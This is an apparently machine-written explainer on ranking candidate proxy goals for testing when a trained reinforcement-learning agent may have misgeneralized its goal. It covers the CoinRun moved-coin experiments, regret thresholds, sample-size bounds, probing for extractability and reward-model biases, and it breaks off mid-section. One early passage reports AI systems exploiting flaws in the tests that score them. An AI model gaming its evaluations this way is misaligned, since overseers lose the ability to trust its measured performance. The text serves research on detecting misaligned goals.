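# Choosing which candidate proxy features to test first when inferring a trained agent's goal

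## Why candidate proxies are ranked before they are tested

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by scoring the outcomes of its actions and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Designers write the scoring rule with an intended goal in mind, such as reaching a coin in a video game. But training covers only some situations, and in those situations other features tend to accompany the intended goal. If the coin is always at the right-hand end of the game world, an agent that heads for the coin and an agent that heads right earn the same score. "Heading right" is then a candidate proxy, a feature that accompanied the intended goal in training and that the agent may be pursuing instead.

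Investigators can find out whether an agent has learned the intended goal or a proxy for it by running a decorrelation test, which places the agent in a situation where the two call for different behaviour. They can usually think of more candidate proxies than they can test this way, so they first need to do triage, which means ranking the candidates to decide which to test and in what order.

### Goals with identical training rewards

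The ambiguity has an exact form. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, consider an environment that comes in many generated instances, or levels, and a policy, which is the rule by which an agent picks its actions. Write $V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$ for the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect in level $\theta$ under the intended goal $R$ (with later rewards counting for less), and $V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)$ for the same quantity under the proxy $\tilde R$. A level fails to distinguish the two goals when

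$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta),$$

that is, when every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. Suppose all the training levels are like this. A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly then earns the highest reward available, and its training score is the same as that of a policy with the intended goal. A few levels that do separate the goals may not help, if they are rare enough for the lost reward to be negligible.

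Because the reward does not settle which policy comes out of training, the outcome depends on inductive biases and on accidents such as the network's random starting weights. Inductive biases, the term used in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), are the built-in leanings of a network and its learning algorithm towards some solutions over others.

The problem arises in current AI systems. Some of them exploit flaws in the tests that score them, and *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a 2026 post on the AI Alignment Forum, lists several motivations that would produce this behavior in training: seeking reward, seeking the appearance of success, or a mix of narrower habits that happened to be rewarded. The post argues that these motivations would lead to very different behavior after deployment. It offers reasoning but no experiment, and a clean experiment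 requires a much simpler setting.

### The coin that moved

CoinRun is a platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure how well trained agents cope with unfamiliar levels. The agent starts at the far left and a single coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between. Only the coin gives reward. A level ends when the agent dies, takes the coin or reaches 1,000 steps. The original design already contained an ambiguity, since reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end were the same event.

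In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a neural network agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 CoinRun levels, where the coin was always at the right end next to a wall. They then tested the agent on levels with the coin at a random accessible spot. The agent generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

The agent still avoided the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it went to the wrong place. If it had simply broken down in unfamiliar surroundings, it would have fallen into pits or stood still. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for a goal other than the intended one. Shah and colleagues show the difference between goal misgeneralization and lost ability in a single agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in a certain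 order by following an expert partner. The agent lost its ability when the researchers flipped its view upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it followed the partner skilfully and received repeated penalties.

Langosco and colleagues also define the distinction formally. They test whether a family of goal-pursuing agents explains the agent's path through the test environment better than a family of "devices", which are fixed rules for reacting to observations. Goal misgeneralization requires that the goal-pursuing family explain the path better and that the test reward be low. In a small grid world, the researchers constructed paths to resemble each kind of failure. The calculated probability of a goal-pursuing agent was 0.9999 for a path to the wrong place and about 0.07 for a path that wandered.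 As *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes, the definition does not specify what counts as low reward, so investigators have to set a threshold themselves, preferably before they see the results.

In CoinRun the threshold needs some care, because an agent that runs right will hit many coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, a study from the company Aligned AI, repeated the experiment on 50,000 test levels. Their agent took the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a crude program that cycled at random through three rightward moves. The trained agent's skill at staying alive could explain the whole difference. Shah and colleagues ran a better-controlled check on a CoinRun agent of their own. They made the coin invisible and left everything else as it was, and the agent's reward hardly changed.

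The original agent may have been weakly attracted to the coin. Langosco and colleagues computed how often a policy blind to the coin would miss it and reach the end, and their agent did so less often, even when every training coin had been at the right. Still, the intended goal of getting the coin does not explain what the agent was mainly doing.

### From nomination to verdict

Moving the coin shows that the agent was not mainly pursuing the coin, but it does not show what the agent was pursuing. Langosco and colleagues note that the behaviour fits both "move right" and "move to the tall wall at the end". An investigation to identify the goal therefore has to consider several candidates, and it has four stages.

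First, people who know the environment (or a language model working from examples) nominate candidate proxies by listing features that accompanied the intended goal. For CoinRun, the list might include moving right, touching the end wall, and reaching the place where the coin usually lies. It might also include finishing the level alive, because taking the coin ends the level.

Before triage, each candidate needs a definition precise enough to measure. "The right" is too loose because it could mean that the agent's horizontal position increases from step to step, that the agent reaches the last column of the level, or that it touches the wall there, and these may no longer coincide if someone alters the wall. With a measurable definition, an investigator can count how often the feature accompanied reward in training and predict what an agent pursuing it would do in a given test. Triage then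 produces an order of testing and a reason for each candidate set aside. The investigator can use these reasons to decide when to restore a candidate. For example, a candidate dropped because the agent would never meet a level without an end wall should return to the list if deployment plans change to include such levels.

The investigator then runs decorrelation tests in the chosen order and reaches a verdict on each candidate tested. Even a high-ranked candidate needs testing, because a promising hypothesis can be false. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a study of explanations for language models' behaviour, compiles claims that a particular edit to a prompt will change how often a model does something. It counts a claim as false if the edit moved the rate by 15 percentage points or less. Every false claim in the collection was a hypothesis that the study's investigator had thought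 promising enough to test.

Shah and colleagues attribute a goal to a system when its behaviour in a setting amounts to doing some task well, whether or not the system represents that goal internally. Other researchers look for goals in a model's internal states, and *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises the more basic problem of defining a goal. A decorrelation test can establish only that an agent behaved as if it pursued a feature in the situations tested, and several candidates may meet that standard.

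This sequence combines parts of research on goal misgeneralization, on the shortcuts that image and text classifiers learn, and on biases in the reward models that help to train language models, but it is not a named standard method. The closest to a complete version is *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), which studies text classifiers. It has a language model propose surface patterns, such as the presence of a negation, and write each one as a small executable test that returns true or false on any text. Statistical filters discard patterns with no reliable link to a label, and a further check on existing data tests whether the classifier over-predicts the label when the pattern is present. For the patterns that remain, a language model does the more demanding work of rewriting texts to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning. A pattern counts as exploited only if removing it shifts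 the classifier's prediction. Screening first also makes sense for agents, because a link in the data doesn't prove that the model uses the pattern, and proving it takes more work than screening. The edits are harder for agents, however, since rebuilding a game level takes far more work than rewriting a sentence.

### Why investigators cannot test everything

Even simple environments contain many candidate proxies, and in more complex ones the number has no obvious limit. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to schedule a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic and keeps booking restaurants after it starts. The absence of a pandemic was one of many fixed features of training, along with the absence of a major war and the availability of cheap clean water, and any of them could matter once it changed. They call for research to estimate what fraction of these fixed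 features cause misgeneralization when they vary. Without that estimate, nobody can say how concerning it is to leave candidates untested.

The list of candidate proxies is even longer for language models, because their training data covers far more than the task. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a language-model agent in a grid world solved its tasks reliably, but the presence of a key that opened nothing influenced its behaviour. The paper's conjecture is that the model had learned the common association between keys and progress in games. An investigator who looked only at the grid world would have had little reason to include the key as a candidate.

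Each candidate may also need its own change to the environment. Moving the coin separates it from the right-hand end of the level, but not from finishing the level alive, because taking the coin ends the level wherever it lies. Separating those two requires rewriting the rules so that play continues after the agent takes the coin. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line. To find out whether colour or shape guided it, they had to build mazes containing a red line and a yellow gem. These tests can be run on an existing agent, but checking that a result holds beyond one training run requires training new agents, and each of their runs took about 30 hours on a graphics processor. That is manageable for a small game-playing network, but repeating the training of a large system would take far more compute.

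It also matters whether one test can distinguish the candidates. "Move right" and "move to the wall" make the same prediction when the coin moves, so Langosco and colleagues needed a second alteration, an end wall that the agent could pass through. An agent aiming for the wall should have stopped there or come back. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, so evidence from inside the network would have favoured "move to the wall", the candidate that the behaviour ruled out.

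Comparing ten candidates with each other takes 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 comparisons, and comparing each with the intended goal takes ten more. One alteration can settle several comparisons at once, so 55 experiments is a ceiling. If every alteration split the remaining possibilities in half, four would be enough to single out one goal among eleven. Real environments rarely allow this, and an agent may follow a mixture of features, in which case there is no single goal to find. The actual number is somewhere between four and 55, and it is usually more than a project can run.

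Four criteria therefore decide the order of testing. The first is training correlation, or how reliably the feature accompanied the intended goal, since an agent that pursued a weakly correlated feature would have scored badly in training. Correlation alone can't settle the order, because in CoinRun as Langosco and colleagues trained it, moving right, the end wall and the coin's usual place all accompanied the coin in every level. The second criterion is ease of representation, or whether the network can pick the feature out of its observations and tends to favour it. Langosco and colleagues expect learned proxies to be easier to learn than the goal they replace. The third is the harm the agent would do if it pursued the feature competently. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) point out in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that better planning can make a wrong goal worse.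 The fourth is the effort and realism of the test, meaning how much work it takes to build a situation where the feature and the goal no longer occur together, and how closely that situation resembles those the agent will meet in use.

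## How strongly a candidate tracked the goal in training

The first step in measuring training correlation is to count how often each candidate proxy occurred with and without the reward. Suppose investigators have a log of 200 training episodes from a game in which a mouse earns a reward for finding cheese in a maze. The mouse found the cheese in 100 episodes. The two candidate proxies are finishing the episode in the right-hand half of the maze and stepping on a blue tile.

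| | Reward | No reward |
|---|---|---|
| Finished in the right half | 70 | 30 |
| Finished in the left half | 30 | 70 |
| Stepped on a blue tile | 9 | 1 |
| Did not step on a blue tile | 91 | 99 |

The two rows for each candidate form a two-by-two table, where $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of rewarded and unrewarded episodes with the feature, and $c$ and $d$ are the corresponding numbers for episodes without it.

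The simplest measure is predictivity, or how reliably the feature indicates the reward. Someone who guessed "reward" whenever the feature was present and "no reward" whenever it was absent would be right in a fraction $(a+d)/(a+b+c+d)$ of episodes. This comes to 70% for the right half and 54% for the blue tile, where tossing a coin would give 50%. The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two yes-or-no quantities:

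$$\phi=\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}.$$

It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no association, and equals 0.40 for the right half and 0.18 for the blue tile. The odds ratio, $ad/bc$, is the odds of a reward when the feature is present divided by the odds when it is absent. It equals 5.4 for the right half and 9.8 for the blue tile, so it ranks the two features in the opposite order.

The order reverses because the odds ratio doesn't account for how common a feature is. The mouse found the cheese in nine of the ten episodes with a blue tile, which is a strong link, but those nine episodes contain only 9% of the rewards, while 70% came from episodes where the mouse finished in the right half. An odds ratio for a rare feature is also based on very few cases. If one more unrewarded episode had included a blue tile, the ratio would have fallen from 9.8 to 4.8. Odds ratios can still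 help discard features with no link to the reward, and UNMASK, the method for text classifiers, uses them as one of its filters. But they are a poor way to rank the features that remain.

### What pursuing the proxy would have cost

All three measures describe what happened under the agent's actual behavior. Whether training would have left a proxy goal in place depends instead on how much reward the agent would have lost by pursuing it.

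A feature can correlate with reward even when an agent pursuing it would earn little, and the reverse can also happen. In a platform game like CoinRun, long survival may well correlate with reward, because agents that die early get nothing. But an agent that pursued survival for its own sake could stand still at the start until time ran out, never taking the coin. Training would penalise that goal heavily despite the positive correlation.

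An experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows the opposite case. Their agent moved through a maze collecting keys and using them to open chests, and only opening a chest gave a reward. Comparing key pickups with reward at each step would have shown no positive link, since picking up a key was never immediately rewarded. However, the training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key was useful and an agent that just gathered keys did well. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

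Abdel Sadek and colleagues measure the cost of a proxy level by level. Their measure uses regret, the shortfall in intended reward compared with the best possible policy:

$$G^{R}(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^{R}(\pi';\theta)-V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

A level is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy has regret greater than a chosen constant $C$ under the intended goal. The share of training levels that are distinguishing is $\alpha$, and the definition assumes that pursuing the proxy perfectly has zero regret in all other levels. The definition deliberately leaves out whether an agent with the intended goal would do badly on the proxy, because training never scores the agent on the proxy.

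In one of their maze environments, the intended goal is to reach the cheese and the proxy is to reach the top-left corner. A maze with the cheese in the corner is not distinguishing. Neither is a maze where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, because every policy earns zero reward there and the maze provides no evidence against the proxy. The cheese was unreachable in about 7% of the mazes from the generator meant to produce distinguishing ones, so an investigator who counted every maze with the cheese outside the corner as distinguishing would overestimate $\alpha$.

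### When a near-optimal agent can still pursue the proxy

Real training finds a policy that is only close to optimal, and $\varepsilon$ is the most its average reward may fall below the optimum. Theorem 1 in the same paper shows that if $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, some policy within this tolerance pursues the proxy in every level.

The proof is short. Scale rewards so that the total in any level lies between 0 and 1, and take a policy $\tilde\pi$ that always does what is best for the proxy, and what is bad for the intended goal wherever the two conflict. In the levels that are not distinguishing, it earns as much as the best policy $\pi^{*}$. In the distinguishing levels it loses some average amount $\bar L$, which cannot exceed 1. Over the training levels $\Lambda$ as a whole, its shortfall is

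$$V^{R}(\pi^{*};\Lambda)-V^{R}(\tilde\pi;\Lambda)=\alpha\bar L\le\alpha\le\varepsilon.$$

For instance, if 1% of levels are distinguishing, the policy loses at most 0.01 on average, and a training run with a tolerance of 0.02 could end with that policy. The same policy may lose far more in deployment, where distinguishing levels may be common.

The middle of this formula is more useful than the theorem for choosing which proxies to test first. A proxy's average loss across all training levels is the share of distinguishing levels multiplied by the average loss in them. A proxy that loses only 0.2 in each distinguishing level could stay within a tolerance of 0.02 even if 10% of levels were distinguishing. A candidate that fails often but loses little each time can therefore be as plausible as one that fails rarely and badly.

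The theorem shows that a policy of this kind exists within the tolerance, but not that training is likely to find it, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave inductive biases out of the analysis. It also doesn't make a candidate safe to drop when $\alpha$ is greater than $\varepsilon$, since an agent could pursue the proxy in some of the distinguishing levels and the intended goal in the rest, and still stay within the tolerance. In practice, nobody knows $\varepsilon$ for a given training run, so the thresholds have to come from experiments.

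### Thresholds in small games

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three grid worlds and trained agents on mixtures containing between 0.001% and 10% distinguishing levels, with 0% and 100% for comparison. Ordinary training here means drawing fresh levels from a fixed mixture, without favouring levels where the agent's regret is high. Each run lasted 200 million steps, or 400 million for Keys and Chests, and they then scored the agent on 256 levels from the distinguishing generator.

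| Environment | Intended goal | Proxy | Distinguishing levels | Share at which misgeneralization stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese away from the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as chests | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 and 10 | About 10% |

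Below these shares, the agents did well on the ordinary levels and scored highly on the proxy in the levels that distinguished it from the goal, so they had not simply lost their abilities.

The CoinRun result from 2022 looks more favourable. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin placed randomly in different shares of the levels, and a share of 2% greatly improved the agents' pursuit of the coin. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe this as preventing goal misgeneralization, which is somewhat stronger than the original wording. They also point out that the earlier study tried no share between 0% and 2%, so the CoinRun threshold could be lower. An agent that runs right hits some of the randomly placed coins anyway, so fewer than 2% of the levels penalised it.

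A share of 2% made a large difference in CoinRun, but in two of the grid worlds misgeneralization continued until the share reached about 10%. Three further experiments help explain why the threshold varies.

In Cheese on a Dish with a share of 0.1%, agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing when training continued past 200 million steps. This fits the theorem, since longer training should reduce the tolerance. But at lower shares the gains were small, even after 1.5 billion steps.

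How the game presented the proxy also mattered. The agent in Cheese on a Dish receives the maze as a stack of grids, and the designers had encoded the dish's position in six grids but the cheese's in only one. When the dish was also in only one grid, ordinary training was fairly resistant to misgeneralization even at small shares. The correlation between dish and cheese was the same in both versions, so a threshold measured in one would have been wrong for the other.

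Finally, it matters how far the goal is from the proxy in the distinguishing levels. If the cheese is two cells from the corner, an agent that heads for the corner still gets most of the way to the cheese. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues moved the cheese only within a square around the corner, ordinary training produced agents that scored poorly on mazes with the cheese anywhere, whatever the size of the square. Similarly, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region near the upper right corner, and their agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

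This suggests a rough rule for ranking candidates. A candidate that would have reduced reward in fewer than 1% of training levels stays near the top of the list, and one that would have reduced it substantially in well over 10% can move down. Between those figures, the ranking depends on the other criteria. The rule is based on a few small games and similar networks, and a much longer training run might well penalise a proxy that fails in fewer than 1% of levels.

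### Estimating the share from a sample

Investigators who have the code that generates the levels may be able to read $\alpha$ from it. Otherwise, they have to sample training levels and check each one. A computer can check simple mazes because the best route is a shortest path. In Keys and Chests, finding the best possible reward in a single level required scoring 21,600 orders of collection, and the researchers still classified levels only by the number of keys and chests.

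Suppose the investigators check $n$ independent levels and find no distinguishing level among them. If the true share is $\alpha$, the probability of this result is $(1-\alpha)^n$. The largest share that still gives the result a probability of at least 5% is

$$\alpha_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

where the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20. This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had seen no complications in a series of operations and were tempted to report a risk of zero.

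With 30 clean levels, the rule gives an upper bound of 10%, which equals the higher of the two grid-world thresholds. The exact calculation gives 9.5%, or 11.6% using the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval. Thirty clean levels are therefore too few to safely exclude a share of 10%. Excluding 1% takes about 300 clean levels, and excluding 0.1% takes about 3,000.

Finding only a few distinguishing levels also leaves their true share uncertain. If 3 of 100 sampled levels are distinguishing, the estimated share is 3%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%, which covers most of the range in which the thresholds fall.

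The levels must also be independent. Thirty episodes of 1,000 steps each count as 30 observations, not 30,000, and replaying a level does not add another. If the sample is too small, the most likely mistake is treating a candidate as perfectly correlated with the goal when training had penalised it. That would waste a decorrelation test on an unlikely candidate, which is a smaller error than dropping a likely one.

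### Where the numbers mislead

In supervised learning, the training data usually exists before the model does. A reinforcement learning agent collects much of its own data, and as Langosco and colleagues note, every update to its policy shifts the distribution it trains on. One result is that the agent's own behaviour can create a correlation, which *Bad Habits* (2023) calls policy confounding. For example, suppose a signal at the start of a maze shows which of two exits has the reward, and the agent always takes the upper path for one exit and the lower path for the other. Its position then carries the same information as the signal, so it can forget the signal, provided the two paths don't overlap. *Breaking Habits* (2025), which studies the same problem, describes the resulting shortcuts as effective only along the agent's usual routes. They can fail in the same maze if something pushes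 the agent onto a different route.

A log from late in training is especially hard to interpret. If the agent always runs right, the "feature absent" row of the table is empty, and neither phi nor the odds ratio can be calculated. Episodes from early in training, when the agent still behaved more or less at random, fill in that row. The share of distinguishing levels is less affected by when the log was recorded, because it depends on the levels and not on what the agent did in them, provided that the generator stayed the same throughout.

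A candidate can also correlate with reward only because it correlates with another candidate. In the invented maze, a third candidate might be finishing on carpet. Suppose carpet covers most of the right half, and the mouse finished on carpet in 80 of the 100 episodes that ended in that half and in 20 of the 100 that ended in the left. If the chance of reward depends only on the side of the maze, 62 of the 100 episodes that ended on carpet brought a reward, compared with 38 of the 100 that did not. Phi for carpet is 0.24, higher than for the blue tile. But the reward rate was 70% in the right half and 30% in the left, whether or not the mouse finished on carpet.

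Splitting the data like this shows that carpet adds no information about the reward once the side is known, but it does not show which of the two the agent learned. Candidates that nearly always occur together should stay together on the list, and investigators should look for a single test that separates them. In CoinRun with the coin always at the end, the data cannot be split this way because the main candidates always occurred together.

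An average over all the training levels can also hide a correlation that holds only in some of them. Suppose a fifth of the levels take place in caves, and half of the cave levels are distinguishing but none of the others are. An agent could then pursue the intended goal in caves and the proxy everywhere else without losing any reward, even though 10% of all levels are distinguishing, which looks high enough to count against the proxy.

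Abdel Sadek and colleagues found this kind of variation in Cheese in the Corner. They tested single agents on 122 mazes with the same walls and starting point but the cheese in different places. Some agents reached the cheese in most positions but not in others. Investigators should therefore compute the share separately for each kind of level they can identify. For the same reason, a rare feature like the blue tile could still be the agent's goal in the mazes that contained one, even if there were only ten.

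### Weak correlations that a model can amplify

Even an accurate correlation may be a poor guide to what a model has learned. The best evidence comes from reward models, which score written responses in place of human judges when developers train a language model. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined five features that reward models may favour: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. Simple correlations can mix up the effects of several features, so for each feature they used a language model to write pairs of responses to 100 questions that differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair by majority vote.

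On average, having more of the feature correlated slightly negatively with human preferences (−0.12) and clearly positively with those of a strong reward model (+0.36). Both figures come from the constructed pairs, not the training data, and the researchers suggest that people may notice a feature more when it is isolated in this way. This may explain part of the gap.

The researchers separately examined a sample of 2,500 training examples. When only one of two responses used lists, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%, barely better than chance. An investigator who ranked the features by these figures would have put lists well ahead of jargon. Lists did have a strong effect on the reward models, which scored the version with lists higher in 89.5% of the constructed pairs. But the models' choices differed from the human majority's in only about 15% of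 cases for lists, compared with more than half for jargon.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the models further on pairs in which the rejected response had the feature and the preferred one did not. The models' disagreement with people fell by 17.1 percentage points for jargon and 22.8 for vagueness, but rose slightly for lists and for agreement with the user. Much like distinguishing levels, the added pairs separated the feature from what people valued.

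Reward models learn from a fixed set of comparisons, so these figures may not apply to agents that act in an environment. But they show that a model can turn a slight imbalance in its training data into a strong preference. A weak correlation with the goal is therefore not enough to rule out a candidate without evidence that pursuing it would have lowered the agent's reward in a substantial share of training levels.

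## Whether the network could represent the feature and would favour it

Two candidate proxies can fit the training rewards equally well, yet the agent may be more likely to have learned one than the other. The second triage criterion, ease of representation, covers such differences. One example is the effect of encoding the dish in six input grids in Cheese on a Dish.

Investigators can check whether the feature reaches the network's inputs by inspecting the data the network receives, or by removing the part that carries the feature. They can estimate whether the network can extract the feature from those inputs by using a probe, which is a small classifier trained on the network's internal activity. Whether training would favour the feature over the intended goal depends on the feature's availability, which is how strongly a network tends to use a feature beyond what its predictivity warrants.

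### What reaches the inputs

Game-playing agents often receive a reduced version of the picture that people see. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, re-examined Langosco and colleagues' yellow-line experiment, in which the agent generally chose a yellow gem over a red line. This suggested that it had learned colour and not shape. However, the game shrinks each picture from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 for the network, which leaves each square in the largest mazes only two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, the line disappeared from the reduced picture about half the time and the gem only about 20% of the time, so the agent often had no visible red line to choose.

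Investigators should therefore save the exact numbers the network receives, after all resizing and recolouring, and count how often the feature is still present. They should also check what the network can remember. The maze agents had no memory, so each decision depended on the current picture alone. They could not have represented a candidate such as "repeat the route from the last episode" unless something in the picture recorded that route.

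With a trained agent, investigators can also remove the feature from the input, as Shah and colleagues did when they made the coin invisible. If the behaviour stays the same, the agent was not relying on that input. A change in behaviour is harder to interpret, because unfamiliar input can disrupt a network even if it did not rely on the removed feature. One of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents, trained to reach a white line, did worse than random movement when it faced two lines that each appeared in only one colour channel.

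An object's absence from the agent's inputs does not rule out every candidate connected with that object. In the simplified mazes, a random agent took 96 steps on average to reach an object, but some trained agents took only 38 when both objects were invisible. Ramanauskas and Şimşek do not know how these agents did this. For the original mazes, they suggest that an agent might learn a rule such as following the left wall, which finds the line whether or not the agent can see it. Before dropping a candidate that never reaches the inputs, investigators should check whether a visible feature or a fixed routine could replace it on the list.

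### Measuring extractability with a probe

A network converts its input into successive layers of numbers, called representations, before it produces an output. To probe for a feature, investigators record these numbers for many observations, label each observation by whether the feature is present, and train a classifier to predict the labels from the numbers. A feature's extractability is how easily a classifier can decode it from the representations.

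The classifier's accuracy is a crude measure of extractability. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that may accurately predict both whether a sentence contains the word "dog" and whether "dog" is the subject of the verb "run", though detecting the word is surely easier. The paper therefore measures extractability with minimum description length (MDL), which Voita and Titov first applied to probes in 2020.

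Imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the network's representations, while only the sender has the labels. The MDL is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit the labels. The sender divides the examples into blocks of increasing length. The first block costs one bit for each yes-or-no label. Both parties then train the same probe on the first block and use its predictions to compress the second. They retrain it on both blocks to compress the third, and continue until the receiver has every label. In symbols,

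$$\mathrm{MDL}=n_1+\sum_{k\ge 2}\;\sum_{i\in B_k}-\log_2 p_{k-1}(y_i\mid x_i),$$

where $n_1$ is the number of examples in the first block, $B_k$ is the $k$-th block, and $p_{k-1}(y_i\mid x_i)$ is the probability that the probe trained on the earlier blocks gave to the correct label. A label costs 1 bit if that probability was 0.5, about 0.015 bits if it was 0.99, and 6.6 bits if it was 0.01.

Suppose there are 1,000 labels in blocks of 100, 200 and 700. For an easy feature, the probe gives each correct label a probability of 0.95 in the second block and 0.99 in the third. The total is 100 + 15 + 10 = 125 bits. For a harder feature, the probe is still guessing in the second block and gives each correct label a probability of 0.9 in the third, for a total of 100 + 200 + 106 = 406 bits. Probes trained on all 1,000 examples might be equally accurate for both features, but the MDL would show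 that the harder one took much more data to learn.

The score depends on how investigators set up the probe. Lovering and colleagues trained the whole network along with the probe, so their figures reflect how readily the network could learn to detect a feature as well as what it already encodes.

The probe also needs observations in which the two features occur separately. If the coin is always beside the end wall, a probe for the coin can succeed by detecting the wall. Investigators must make some pictures with the coin elsewhere, which is part of the work of a decorrelation test. But the probe needs only pictures, and editing a picture is easier than making a playable level.

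### Predicting which feature a model will use

Lovering and colleagues started from the puzzle of why BERT, a language model released in 2018, used a worse feature than one it could represent. Probes could recover who did what to whom in a sentence with more than 90% accuracy. Yet after further training to judge whether one sentence implies another, BERT treated "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying that the judge followed the lawyer, because the two sentences contain the same words. In 90% of the training examples with this kind of overlap, the first sentence did imply the second.

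"Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models" proposes that two quantities predict which of two features a model will use. The first is their relative extractability, $\mathrm{MDL}(s)/\mathrm{MDL}(t)$, where $s$ is the misleading feature (the candidate proxy) and $t$ is the target feature that determines the correct answer. A ratio below 1 means that the proxy is easier to extract. The second is the share of training examples that contain the proxy without the target, called counterexamples. For an agent, the equivalent is training levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal.

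In the first experiment, a small network classified invented sequences of ten numbers. The proxy was always the presence of the number 2, while the target varied in difficulty. When the target was the presence of the number 1, the ratio was about 1.3, and the network made no errors once 0.1% of its training examples were counterexamples. When the target was that the first number equals the last, the ratio was 0.001, and the network kept relying on the proxy even when a large share of the examples contradicted it.

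The second experiment used 20 sets of English sentences, which models had to classify as grammatical or ungrammatical. In one set, the target was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the proxy was length, because grammatical sentences tended to be longer. For each set, the researchers trained models with shares of counterexamples from 0% to 50% and recorded the lowest share at which a model scored almost perfectly. The easier the target was to extract relative to the proxy, the fewer counterexamples the model needed. The rank correlation between relative extractability and the share needed was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5, and between −0.50 and −0.74 for the other three models. In most cases, the ratio of the target's extractability to the proxy's predicted the result better than the extractability of either feature alone. When the target was easier to extract than the proxy, models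 learned it without any counterexamples.

These results came from artificial sentences with one proxy at a time. Lovering and colleagues point out that the results also do not show that extractability causes a model to use a feature, because the researchers did not change a feature's extractability and observe the effect. A reliable prediction would be enough for choosing which proxies to test first, provided that it also holds for reinforcement learning.

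### The same prediction in reinforcement learning

Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, repeated the test with GPT-2, a language model that continues a given text. They added small cues to the openings of film reviews and rewarded the model for writing a positive continuation when the target cue was present and a negative one when it was absent. A second cue, the proxy, accompanied the target in training except in the counterexamples. Another language model supplied the reward by judging how positive each text was.

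| Target cue | Proxy cue | MDL ratio | Counterexamples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces near the start | Opening hyphen | 0.19 | 50% |
| High rating out of ten | The word "review" | 0.57 | 5% |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | Opening "A" | 0.65 | 1% |
| Dollar sign | Hash sign | 1.33 or 1.58, depending on their order | None |
| Opening hyphen | Even number of spaces near the start | 5.64 | None |

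The last column gives the share of training prompts that had to contradict the proxy before the model earned high reward on prompts containing the proxy without the target. The top and bottom rows use the same two cues with their roles exchanged. The model learned the hyphen without counterexamples when it was the target, but half of the training prompts had to contradict it when it was the proxy. This is the clearest sign that the required share depends on which feature is easier to extract. That dependence matters for the thresholds for distinguishing levels, because a share of 10% stopped misgeneralization in the small grid worlds but would not have been enough when the hyphen was the proxy.

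Cruz and colleagues discarded training runs in which the model failed to learn the basic task, so their results describe only successful runs. Adding counterexamples did not always teach the model the target. With most of the harder cues, the model still earned little reward on prompts that contained the target without the proxy, a combination it had never seen in training. In the hardest task, when counterexamples were common, its reward fell even on prompts with both cues. The researchers suggest that it had learned to write negative text regardless of the prompt. A model that rejects the proxy may therefore still not have learned the goal.

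The task was also a limited form of reinforcement learning, because GPT-2 wrote one continuation for each prompt and its output did not affect which prompt came next. An agent that moves through mazes and collects its own data may learn differently, especially if its network starts from random weights instead of pretrained ones.

### How availability can outweigh predictivity

Extractability compares how easily a probe can learn two features. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) studies what makes a network prefer one of them, using datasets in which predictivity and availability can be controlled separately. Each example has a label $y$ of +1 or −1 and two hidden numbers, $z_s$ for the shortcut feature (corresponding to a candidate proxy) and $z_c$ for the core feature (corresponding to the intended goal). Each number tends to have the same sign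 as the label, and a feature's predictivity $\rho$ is the probability that the signs match.

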